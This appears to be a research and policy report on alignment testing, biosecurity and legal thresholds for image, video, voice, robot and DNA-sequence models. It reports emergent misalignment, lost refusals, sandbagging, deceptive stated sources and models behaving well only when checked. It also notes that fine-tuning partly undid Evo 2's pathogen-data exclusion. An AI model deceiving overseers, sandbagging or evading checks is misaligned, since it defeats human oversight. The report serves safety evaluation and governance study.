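Planning in video could make a model harder to monitor. Developers check a language model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before an answer. Google DeepMind rated 99.98 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning comprehensible, but warned that this readability may be fragile. Wiedemer and colleagues compared the frames of a video to such written steps. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) found that diffusion models reason mostly during the steps that turn noise into a video, rather than from frame to frame. When a model solves a maze, several routes appear at once in the early steps, and the model gradually drops the worse ones. The finished video doesn't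 show the rejected routes, so a developer who wanted to monitor the planning would have to inspect half-finished videos. They would have to do so early, since a study by He and colleagues found that later steps mostly refine the first guess and seldom correct it.

### Whether bad training spreads

A model can also become misaligned without any ability to scheme. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions 20 per cent of the time, openly saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this emergent misalignment and describe it as "non-goal-directed". Since the effect needs no lasting goal, it might also occur in models that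 draw or speak.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small open model that takes in pictures and answers in text, on 1,500 examples that each paired a photograph of a face with a racist answer. They then asked it about everyday pictures, and another AI model scored its answers for misalignment from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 1.4 before the training to 70.7 after it, but reached only 41.2 on questions without pictures. When the fine-tuning changed fewer of the model's parameters, the scores were 39.1 with pictures and 1.2 without, so a text-only test would have found almost no misalignment.

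Gulati and Raval conclude that text tests may seriously underestimate the damage in models that accept images. Picture questions may instead have drawn worse answers because they were more like the training examples, all of which included a picture. Everyday photographs also often show people, so a model trained on racist remarks can easily make one about them. Betley and colleagues found a similar pattern within text, where models fine-tuned on code misbehaved more when they had to answer in a code format. Researchers could separate the two explanations by fine-tuning a model on racist text alone and testing it with and without pictures. Under either explanation, developers should test a model with the form of input used to fine-tune it.

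The size of the effect is also uncertain. Gulati and Raval used one model with four billion parameters and counted the worst of three answers to each question, though they report the same trends when averaging the answers. In text, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and the effect was concentrated in families with more than 200 billion parameters. Such a strong result in a small model is therefore surprising, and it needs to be repeated on other models before anyone relies on it.

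Researchers also disagree about how easily developers can prevent the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that stopping training early avoided it in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of the performance on the intended task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, after following the training of a single family of models. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier studies had reported that a little corrective training restores good behaviour, but most of that recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

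The closest experiment on audio models tested a narrower question, whether harmless training weakens refusals. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) took three models that understand speech and fine-tuned them on harmless recordings. Beforehand, all three gave harmful answers to fewer than 8 per cent of the spoken requests in one standard test. Afterwards the rate usually rose, to 87 per cent in the worst case, but it fell in some conditions. The models still detected harmful requests internally but had stopped refusing them. A written safety instruction brought the rate back to nearly zero.

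A model that has lost its refusals is dangerous because someone could use it to get help with a weapon, but it has not become hostile to its users. Betley and colleagues compared the two problems in text models and found that those trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the broad misbehaviour of those trained on insecure code. The audio result is therefore evidence about misuse. It is a good reason to repeat refusal tests in speech after any fine-tuning, but it provides little evidence about whether a voice model could become generally hostile.

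Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on an image or video generator. Researchers could easily design one by fine-tuning a generator on subtly dangerous pictures, such as wiring diagrams without an earth connection, and then asking for unrelated ones, such as a first-aid poster or a child's bedroom. The results would be harder to interpret, because a poster that showed the wrong treatment for a burn might come from a misaligned generator or simply a bad one. The researchers would therefore also need to test the generator's accuracy on subjects where a mistake could hurt nobody. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that even text tests can confuse misalignment with lost ability. They also warn that models with similar overall scores can misbehave in very different ways, and propose tracking eight kinds of misbehaviour separately.

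Emergent misalignment seems more likely in an image generator built into a language model than in a separate one. Betley and colleagues suspect that it depends on the model's apparent intent during training, when it acts as an assistant that deliberately gives users bad code. GPT-4o's image generator is part of a model that was also trained as an assistant, while DALL·E 3 was trained only on captioned images.

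### Robots and simulated worlds

Robot-control models are almost the reverse of image generators, because they can act on the world directly but often have little ability to make their own plans. Engineers usually start with a model that handles pictures and text, and train it to imitate recorded demonstrations of a robot at work. According to *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), this training gradually overwrites what the original model had learned about images and language. It could also overwrite what the model learned in safety training. If it did, a developer that cited the original model's alignment results would not be describing the robot-control model.

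The same paper reports that a robot's movements can fail to match what it says, and that standard tests of handling objects do not reveal this. Such a robot might describe a safe movement and then make a different one. This would look like deception, but it would happen because the robot learned to speak and move from separate examples. The paper's remedy is to train both skills on the same camera images. Testers looking for deception should first rule out this simpler fault, for instance by asking the robot which way it is about to move an ordinary cup and then watching what it does.

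Some designs make the tests easier to apply. *FineVLA* (2026) uses a design with one part that reasons slowly about pictures and words and another that generates the movements. Testers can question the first part about its plans as they would a language model, but the second outputs only movements. In *RoboAlign*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) train a model to reason in ordinary language before it chooses an action, and reward it for accurate actions. A monitor could read that reasoning before the robot moved. But this reward does not require the reasoning to stay readable or to match the real reason for a movement, so the developer would have to keep checking both.

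Robot developers have given more attention to physical safety than to scheming. When Google DeepMind introduced its Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, it also released ASIMOV, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell when an action would be dangerous. This priority is sensible because a robot that puts a plastic bowl on a hot stove has probably failed to recognize the danger. A single robot arm also wouldn't be a catastrophic risk under OpenAI's definition, however badly it behaved. Tests for loss of control would matter much more for a model that ran thousands of robots at once, or for a general assistant that could give robots orders.

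A world model generates surroundings that change in response to someone's actions, like a video game with no programmed rules. Google DeepMind announced one called Genie 3 in August 2025 and at first gave access only to a small group of academics and creators. A world model has no task to pursue and nobody to deceive, so a scheming test would find nothing. The risk is more in the systems developers train inside it. If simulated objects sometimes pass through thin walls, a robot trained there might learn to push things into walls. Developers may also want to use simulated worlds for safety tests, but these work only if the model being tested can't tell that its surroundings are artificial, since a model that could tell might behave well only until it was in a real factory.

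World models and video generators could also become part of a robot. Wiedemer and colleagues had Veo 3 generate videos of skilled hand movements but did not test it with real robots. If an engineer added a program that turned such videos into motor commands, the generator could control a robot without being changed itself. The developer would then need to assess the whole robot, just as it would need to assess a voice model together with the model that does its background work.

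### Alignment tests for an image system that reasons

Among image products, alignment tests make the most sense for those that can search and use tools, such as the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0. Developers could use some of their language-model tests on these products with few changes.

Tests of whether a model is honest about its past actions can be applied almost unchanged to models that draw, speak or move. Outside testers checked whether Gemini 3 Pro deceived users or developers about what it had done. Testers could ask an image system for a chart of official rainfall figures, give it a search tool that sometimes fails, and compare the chart and its stated source with the record of the searches. Charting invented numbers and attributing them to a real weather service would be a clear failure, and repeated trials could show whether this happened more often when the system had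 less reason to expect a check. The same method suits voice models that delegate tasks to a background model, since a voice model might tell a caller that a table is booked when the background model had failed to book it.

The customer-support test of stealth could be adapted to use pictures. The system would produce 50 illustrations for a catalogue and compare each with a photograph of the real product, while another program checked a few of the comparisons. A system that skipped comparisons only when it expected no check would show some of the stealth ability that Google DeepMind looks for. Skipping them would also be a small version of decision sabotage, since people base decisions on charts and illustrations as well as text.

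Sandbagging could invalidate OpenAI's tests in which a model answers exam questions inside an image. A model that could reason about its situation might deliberately draw an illegible answer to hide its capabilities. Testers could compare the legibility of its answers to dangerous biology questions with that of its answers to harmless questions of the same length. If only the dangerous answers were illegible, testers would need to find out whether ordinary safety training had caused this before they suspected sandbagging.

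Developers can check whether the system's written reasoning is readable, as Google DeepMind did for Gemini 3 Pro. They can also check whether that reasoning matches the finished picture. A mismatch is not necessarily deceptive, since *ViGoR-Bench* notes that a model may "think" correctly and still fail to draw the answer.

Other tests would be uninformative for an image system that lacks the tools they require. The situational-awareness test with the short answer limit requires a model to edit its own settings, so a system without access to those settings would fail however much it understood. Tests of code sabotage and self-replication need a model that can write and run programs. Research sabotage tests would be uninformative for the same reason OpenAI gives for leaving AI self-improvement out of its image cards. A score of zero on these tests, as on a hacking exercise for a video generator,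 would be less informative than a list of the system's tools. The tests would become worth running if OpenAI or a customer connected the system to a coding tool.

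## Narrow models with a dangerous speciality

Models trained on DNA or protein sequences are the best counterexample to most arguments for a shorter list of tests, which assume that a model that does less is also less dangerous. These models can't hold a conversation, write code or search the web, and would fail almost every test developers run on language models. Yet Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a policy paper from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, call such tools "narrow but highly capable" and warn that people could misuse them at several steps in developing a biological weapon.

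### What a sequence model predicts or designs

Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute released with the chip maker Nvidia in February 2025, learned to predict the next letter in a strand of DNA, much as a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. Its training data contained 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so those that the model rates as improbable are often harmful. Researchers can therefore use Evo 2 to assess mutations without training it for that task. It was over 90 per cent accurate at separating benign from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025).

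The same model can write new DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues gave it the beginning of a small bacterium's genome and had it continue. Nearly 70 per cent of the genes it generated resembled known protein families, compared with 18 per cent for the previous version. The researchers checked this with software, so the result doesn't show that the DNA would work in a living cell.

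ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins from a partial description of their sequence, structure or function. One of its designs is a glowing protein whose sequence is only 58 per cent similar to the closest known one, according to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules. It doesn't design anything, although it is partly based on the same earlier work as tools that do.

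All three give users a sequence, a score or a structure, but no advice on what to do next. The user has to know which protein is worth studying, whether the output is plausible and how to check it in a laboratory. Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) therefore say in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* that people need scientific expertise to use narrow biology models effectively.

That makes OpenAI's High threshold in biology a poor fit, because it concerns help to novices, and a novice could do very little with Evo 2. The company's Critical threshold, which covers help that lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, is closer to the concern with these models. A developer that checked only for help to novices might clear a sequence model because beginners can't use it, without learning what a trained biologist could do with it.

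### What the developers did at release

The evidence published with Evo 2 is the most informative of the three. Brixi and colleagues excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. To test whether this had worked, they measured the model's perplexity, which shows how badly it predicts the next letter of DNA. DNA has four letters, so a perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 4 would mean random guessing. Perplexity was high on the excluded viruses. The model's ratings of mutations in proteins from human viruses also did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and when red-teamers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random.

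These tests suited Evo 2, which can't read English and so couldn't be assessed with a written virology exam. Brixi and colleagues also worked on the safeguards with outside experts who, after Evo 1's release, had warned about the risks of fully open models.

Arc Institute's announcement describes the exclusion as covering "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms", but the paper describes leaving out only viruses. Bacteria stayed in, and *Mycoplasma genitalium*, the small bacterium in the genome experiment, infects people. The published tests of the exclusion were also about viruses, so they support a narrower conclusion than the announcement suggests.

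A more serious limit is that Arc released the model's parameters, code and training data, so anyone can download them and continue the training. Brixi and colleagues warn that this "may circumvent" the exclusion. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes an experiment that partly circumvented it. After further training on viruses that infect humans, Evo 2 predicted other such viruses better than the released version could. Better prediction falls well short of designing a working virus. But an inability argument, as Clymer and colleagues define it, has to hold after fine-tuning, and this evidence makes the argument for Evo 2 weaker than the original tests suggest. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary from July 2026, argues that evaluations before release should allow for what a model might gain from additional data. Such tests belong before release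 because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

EvolutionaryScale let people download only a small version of ESM3, for non-commercial use, and offered the main model in a closed beta, as Nagel (2024) reported. For the small version, the company removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* notes that leaving out viral proteins noticeably reduced ESM3's performance on tests related to viruses. Splitting the release makes sense because a company can still control access to the version it keeps on its own servers.

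For AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind relied more on judgement. It consulted more than 50 experts, in fields from DNA synthesis to national security, and carried out an ethics and safety assessment, which an internal council reviewed. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the model does not materially increase risk compared with "other readily available state-of-the-art structure prediction tools". They explain their reasoning but report no test scores.

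The comparison in that conclusion becomes weaker over time because each release is judged against the tools already available. Ten releases could each meet the standard by adding little, but together add a great deal. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids this by always comparing with the tools of 2021.

Google DeepMind also blocked a small number of viral protein sequences on the free AlphaFold server, as a trial of screening for more powerful models. It could do this because users sent their requests to Google's computers. But the restricted release also prevented other scientists from inspecting the model or building on it. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, a critical article from a society of biochemists, points out that the company had earlier published the code for AlphaMissense, a model of genetic mutations, and withheld only parts of it on safety grounds.

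### How rare such precautions are

Most developers of biological models do much less. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience drew up an index of the most advanced tools. According to Zakaria (2026) in *Global Risk Index*, they identified 1,131 tools in eight categories, selected 57 and gave each a combined score based on factors including its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 were "Red", or of high concern, and 15 were "Amber", which called for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 required no immediate action.

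Of the tools with high misuse potential, 61.5 per cent were fully open source, according to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That matches 8 of the 13 Red tools, so counting one more or one fewer as fully open source would move the figure by almost eight percentage points. The index concentrated on the most advanced tools, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all biological models is dangerous.

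Epoch AI has surveyed biological AI models for safeguards rather than dangers. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025) reported that fewer than 3 per cent of more than 360 models had any safeguards. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a larger Epoch AI survey, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Epoch AI searched academic databases, used language models to sort about 34,000 candidate papers and extract details, and checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard.

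Only 3.2 per cent of these models had a documented safeguard, and 2.3 per cent had been through a reported test for dangerous abilities. Both figures overstate the rates for specialised tools, because the survey includes leading general language models, 95 per cent of which had safeguards. Only 1.4 per cent of the other models did. Epoch AI's percentages imply that about 17 specialised models had any safeguard and about nine had a reported test.

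The survey probably missed some safeguards. Nobody manually checked most of the entries where the software found none, and a developer may have described a safeguard outside its paper. Many of the models may also not need safeguards. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, stresses that biological tools do not all present the same risk, and sets aside many that only classify or interpret data. The share of Red tools with safeguards would be more useful than the share of all models with them.

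Nearly all the language models with safeguards filtered requests or answers during use, but only about one of the 17 specialised models did. Eleven relied on further training and six on leaving out data, and someone with a downloaded copy may be able to undo either kind of protection. Retraining is also common in this field, where 253 of the 1,196 models were fine-tuned versions of earlier ones.

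Size is a poor guide to which of these models deserve attention. The largest training runs for biology models use roughly a hundredth of the computing power of the largest general ones, and Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on data than on computing power. US policy once accounted for this by setting a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the order containing that threshold has since been rescinded (Peppin et al., 2025).

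RAND is turning its index into a continuously updated observatory. It plans a calculator in which developers enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, and get a risk estimate and suggested safeguards. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate.

### What narrowness removes and what it leaves

Narrowness removes some of the danger. Far fewer people can use a sequence model than a chatbot. The model can't plan a project, order materials or explain why an experiment failed, and a weapon requires laboratory work that no sequence can replace. The remaining danger is that the model can help with a step at which even a skilled biologist might otherwise fail.

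Experts disagree about how much these models would help an attacker. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a summary of a report by the US National Academies, describes current models as limited in their ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. Griffin and colleagues knew of no credible report of anyone trying to use a biological design model to do harm, and they cite practitioners who think that attackers have much easier options. But in an exercise organised by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, technical and counter-terrorism experts judged a fictional pandemic made possible by AI and biotechnology to be plausible and deeply concerning. Their judgement doesn't establish how likely such a pandemic is. The evidence justifies testing the most capable sequence models, but it doesn't show that any of them has already made an attack feasible.

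The need for expertise may not protect against misuse for long. An AI agent, a general model that can plan and use tools, could supply some of the missing expertise and operate the sequence model for its user. The Frontier Model Forum is mainly concerned with this combination, and Zakaria argues that it could lower the barriers to misuse. RAND has designed a two-part test of whether language models can choose the right biological tool for a task and whether they can carry out simple operations with tools such as ESM3. Neither developer can assess the combination by testing only its own model. The agent's developer is better placed to assess it because it can add the tool to its tests, while the developer of an open sequence model can't know which agents people will connect to it.

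### What follows for pictures and sound

A model can be narrow in the form of its output or in the range of subjects it has learned about. Evo 2 is narrow in both ways, and its one subject is relevant to biological weapons. An image generator is narrow only in form, since its training pictures may cover anything, including chemical plants. Developers can therefore use a model's output format to decide how to test it, but not which risks to rule out.

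To decide that, the developer has to ask which dangerous task the model could help with, and whom it would help. A music generator probably helps with none, so a sentence explaining why would be enough. A voice model that can imitate a particular person could help someone impersonate a defence minister on the telephone, even if the model has little scientific knowledge. An image generator that draws accurate laboratory diagrams could help teach a novice to handle equipment.

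Specialising a model can change the answer. Suppose a company fine-tuned an image generator on engineering drawings of industrial plants. The new, narrower model would probably be worse at most subjects, so its scores on a general set of tests might fall. But its drawings might be accurate enough to help a saboteur find a weak point. The company would learn more by asking a few plant engineers to examine the drawings than by repeating all the tests.

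Removing dangerous training data is likely to work less well for pictures than for DNA. Brixi and colleagues could remove a whole group of viruses because genome databases label each sequence by organism. Dangerous technical drawings carry no such label, and an image generator built into a language model could still use what that model had learned from text. A developer that removed such drawings from the training data would still have to check what the model can draw.

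## What the law requires of non-language models

Laws in the European Union and California already limit developers' freedom to choose which models to assess for catastrophic risk, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. Whether a law covers a model depends mainly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Regulators measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP takes a hundred times as much computation as training one with 10²³.

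### The European Union's two thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, every provider (usually the developer) of a "general-purpose" model has basic duties, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce those risks. These duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began, such as GPT-4o with its image generator, have until August 2027 to comply.

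The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently do a wide range of tasks. Because this is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or make images or video from text. An earlier draft set the threshold at 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it because the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic and non-profit research groups.

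The Commission put language on the list because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It considers image and video models narrower, but included them because they can make many kinds of pictures, which people use for many different tasks. It based their inclusion on this versatility, not on whether their pictures could be dangerous.

The rule has exceptions for models that can do only a few things well. The Commission's examples, all trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, include models that transcribe speech, sharpen images, write songs or read text aloud. A conversational voice model such as GPT-Live can discuss almost anything, so it probably counts if it was trained with enough compute. A program that only reads a script in a cloned voice probably doesn't count, although it may be better for impersonating a defence minister. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European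 Commission's *General FAQ*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples, all of them language models.

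A provider can contest the presumption, but has to supply the evidence. The European Commission advises including benchmark results, the forms of input and output, and the tools the model is expected to use. A provider can argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, which safety cases call an inability argument, but the Commission will not exempt a model because safeguards make it safe, which is a control argument. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument and the facts behind it later change substantially, the provider has to notify the Commission again.

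The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of users, the forms of input and output, and the state of the art in each modality. A very popular image generator could therefore come under the stricter duties even if it took little computation to train.

### When a generator counts as part of a language model

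The compute figure depends on what counts as the same model. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the first large training run as part of that model's lifecycle. An image generator that Google or OpenAI develops from one of its language models would therefore probably keep that model's legal status, including any systemic risk. For a generator trained from scratch, compute is counted from zero, so the providers of two equally good image generators could have very different duties.

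A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For example, a start-up that adds image output to an open language model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take on duties of its own only if it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP for the change, which few start-ups could afford.

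Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, is harder to classify. Providers can leave out the compute that went into the large model, but they must count the compute used to generate training examples that are not public. A fast voice model that imitates a much larger language model might therefore fall below 10²⁵ FLOP. But the Commission also mentions distillation when it explains why it interprets a model's lifecycle broadly, so a provider's own small version may still count as the same model as the large one, and the guidelines do not resolve whether it does.

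### Four risks that every provider must consider

Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which OpenAI and Google both signed in 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that signatories must always consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
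- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

A provider has to write scenarios for each of the four risks, run evaluations, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Models that only generate images are not exempt. The EU in effect applies the same list of risks to every model above its higher threshold, though few models are above it.

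The Code is flexible about tests, but signatories must evaluate a model "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk", using methods that suit both the model and the risk. For an image generator, suitable methods might include having an expert review its diagrams or having it answer exam questions inside an image. OpenAI has tried both. Tests must also reflect how people are likely to use the model, so testers should give the generator a search tool if the product has one.

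Signatories must generally use the most advanced methods available, but the preamble allows simpler ones that can "conclusively" rule out a risk. A developer could therefore argue that a video generator's design prevents it from carrying out a cyberattack, but the design alone would not rule out the generator helping someone with a biological attack.

The Code covers manipulation more broadly than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's own framework. As a signatory, OpenAI has to assess manipulation for every model with systemic risk, although its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. Samwald and colleagues emphasize conversations, as Google DeepMind does in its threshold, but their definition also includes deceiving decision-makers, so it would cover a fake video of a general ordering a missile launch.

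Signatories must also consider other risks, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. They may not have to do much more, because a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Editing a photograph to make someone appear undressed doesn't require those abilities, so a provider could reasonably argue that this harm, however widespread, is not legally systemic.

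Signatories send a detailed report to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must give the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. Signatories publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A provider with a thin system card may therefore have sent regulators a thorough report that the public hasn't seen.

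### Lighter duties for a model like one already assessed

The Code also has a rule for developers who want to rely on an earlier model's results, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o's image generator. A model can qualify as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
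3. The provider knows of no difference in design, abilities, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies does not need outside evaluators or a published summary. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment.

The second condition requires more than most image cards provide. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o's image generator, which predates the Code, and Google's two image cards give no scores showing that the generator is comparable to the language model.

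The provider has to make the comparison separately for each risk. An image generator should easily qualify on cyberattack risk but would probably fail the first condition on manipulation risk. The result for biology would depend on how much its diagrams help a novice.

One weakness of the rule is that the reference model may not have gone through the Code's full assessment. A model already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference without it, if nothing else suggests that the model's risks are unacceptable. A provider could therefore compare a new image generator with an older model that was tested mostly in text.

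### California and New York

California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's for systemic risk. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Whether a video generator fits this definition is debatable, since it can depict almost anything but only as video. The compute figure includes later training that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model, so an image generator built from a very large language model could exceed that threshold.

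California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. The casualty and damage thresholds are both far below those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

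The definition does not list manipulation. A voice agent that defrauded people on its own could be covered, because the listed crimes include theft by false pretence, but only if it caused more than $1 billion of losses in one incident. The same fraud committed by a criminal using a cloned voice would not meet the definition, because a human would be in charge. A fake video that frightened a government into war would not fit any of the three routes unless the model had escaped control or committed one of the listed crimes on its own.

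The law also excludes information that people can find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The statute does not settle whether this exclusion covers a clear, labelled drawing that an image generator makes from a published written protocol. A developer could say that it does, because the information is already public. But the change of form creates the risk if the drawing helps a novice do something that the written version did not.

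Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a report with basic facts about the model, including the types of output it produces. A system card can serve as this report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the involvement of outside evaluators. These large developers define in their own frameworks which changes are substantial enough to require a new report, so adding image output to a language model may or may not require one.

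Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, unless they act reasonably and in good faith. This rule gives some legal weight to a developer's explanation, in a system card, of why it left out a test. The rule would not apply to a card for a separate image generator below the compute threshold.

Legislators narrowed the bill by excluding foundation models below the threshold and dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030, according to a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis. In the final text, they acknowledge that smaller models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation.

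New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, using the same compute figure of 10²⁶. That version defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. It would also have covered some models distilled from a frontier model, possibly including small voice models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

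### A lower threshold for biology, since revoked

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order did not require companies to publish the results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

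Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, shows how much difference the lower figure made. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. For many language models, training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of units of training data. Evo 2 has a different design, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 22 times the order's biological threshold but only about 2% of its general one.

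California's law doesn't cover a model of Evo 2's size. Evo 2 was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP but generates neither language nor pictures, so the EU's rule of thumb suggests that it is not general-purpose. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about models trained only to simulate weather or physical systems. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can use it to designate only models that are already general-purpose. Current laws are therefore likely to miss specialised models that there is good reason to test.

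### One video model under each law

Suppose a company trains a text-to-video model on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days. The European Commission estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed used. It puts the H100's peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. If the chips run at 40 per cent of that, the total is 10,000 × 5,184,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

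Under EU rules, this model is probably general-purpose, because it makes video from text and its training compute is about 200 times the first threshold. It is also about twice the threshold for systemic risk, so the company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross that threshold. This could be before training starts, since companies plan their computing in advance.

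The company could then argue that its model is much less capable than leading language models. Scores like Sora 2's, which were well below those of leading language models on expert science questions, would support this argument. The Commission might reply that the model is among the most advanced at making video. The Act's definition refers to the most advanced general-purpose models of any kind, which favours the company, but under Annex XIII, the state of the art in each modality counts. The company must carry out the full duties while the Commission decides.

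The same model uses about a fifth of the training compute at which California's law would cover it, so the company would have no duties for it there, whatever its revenue. The company would have to train for about 290 days on the same chips to reach that threshold. Biden's order would not have covered the model either.

The table adds two more models, an image generator and a voice model. The image generator is the Commission's example, a diffusion model trained for 200,000 hours of chip time. The voice model is hypothetical, and its developer built it from a large language model.

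| Law | Image generator, about 10²³ FLOP | Video model, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Voice model, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose | Borderline | Probably | Probably |
| EU, systemic risk | Only if designated | Presumed | Presumed |
| California | No | No | Probably |
| 2023 US order, revoked | No | No | Yes |

Compute determines most of these entries. If the video company stopped training after 29 days, its model would fall just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, though its fakes might be almost as convincing. Modality directly matters mainly in the EU, where it helps determine whether a model is general-purpose and which tests suit it. In California it matters only indirectly, through the requirement for generality of output.

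Training compute is a reasonable first filter for risks that depend on broad knowledge or skill, because models trained with more compute usually know more and reason better. It is a poor filter for impersonation, since a small model may copy a voice well enough to fool the speaker's colleagues. Regulators would learn more about that risk from how closely a product can imitate a real person, how many people can use it, and whether the developer blocks imitation of public officials' voices.
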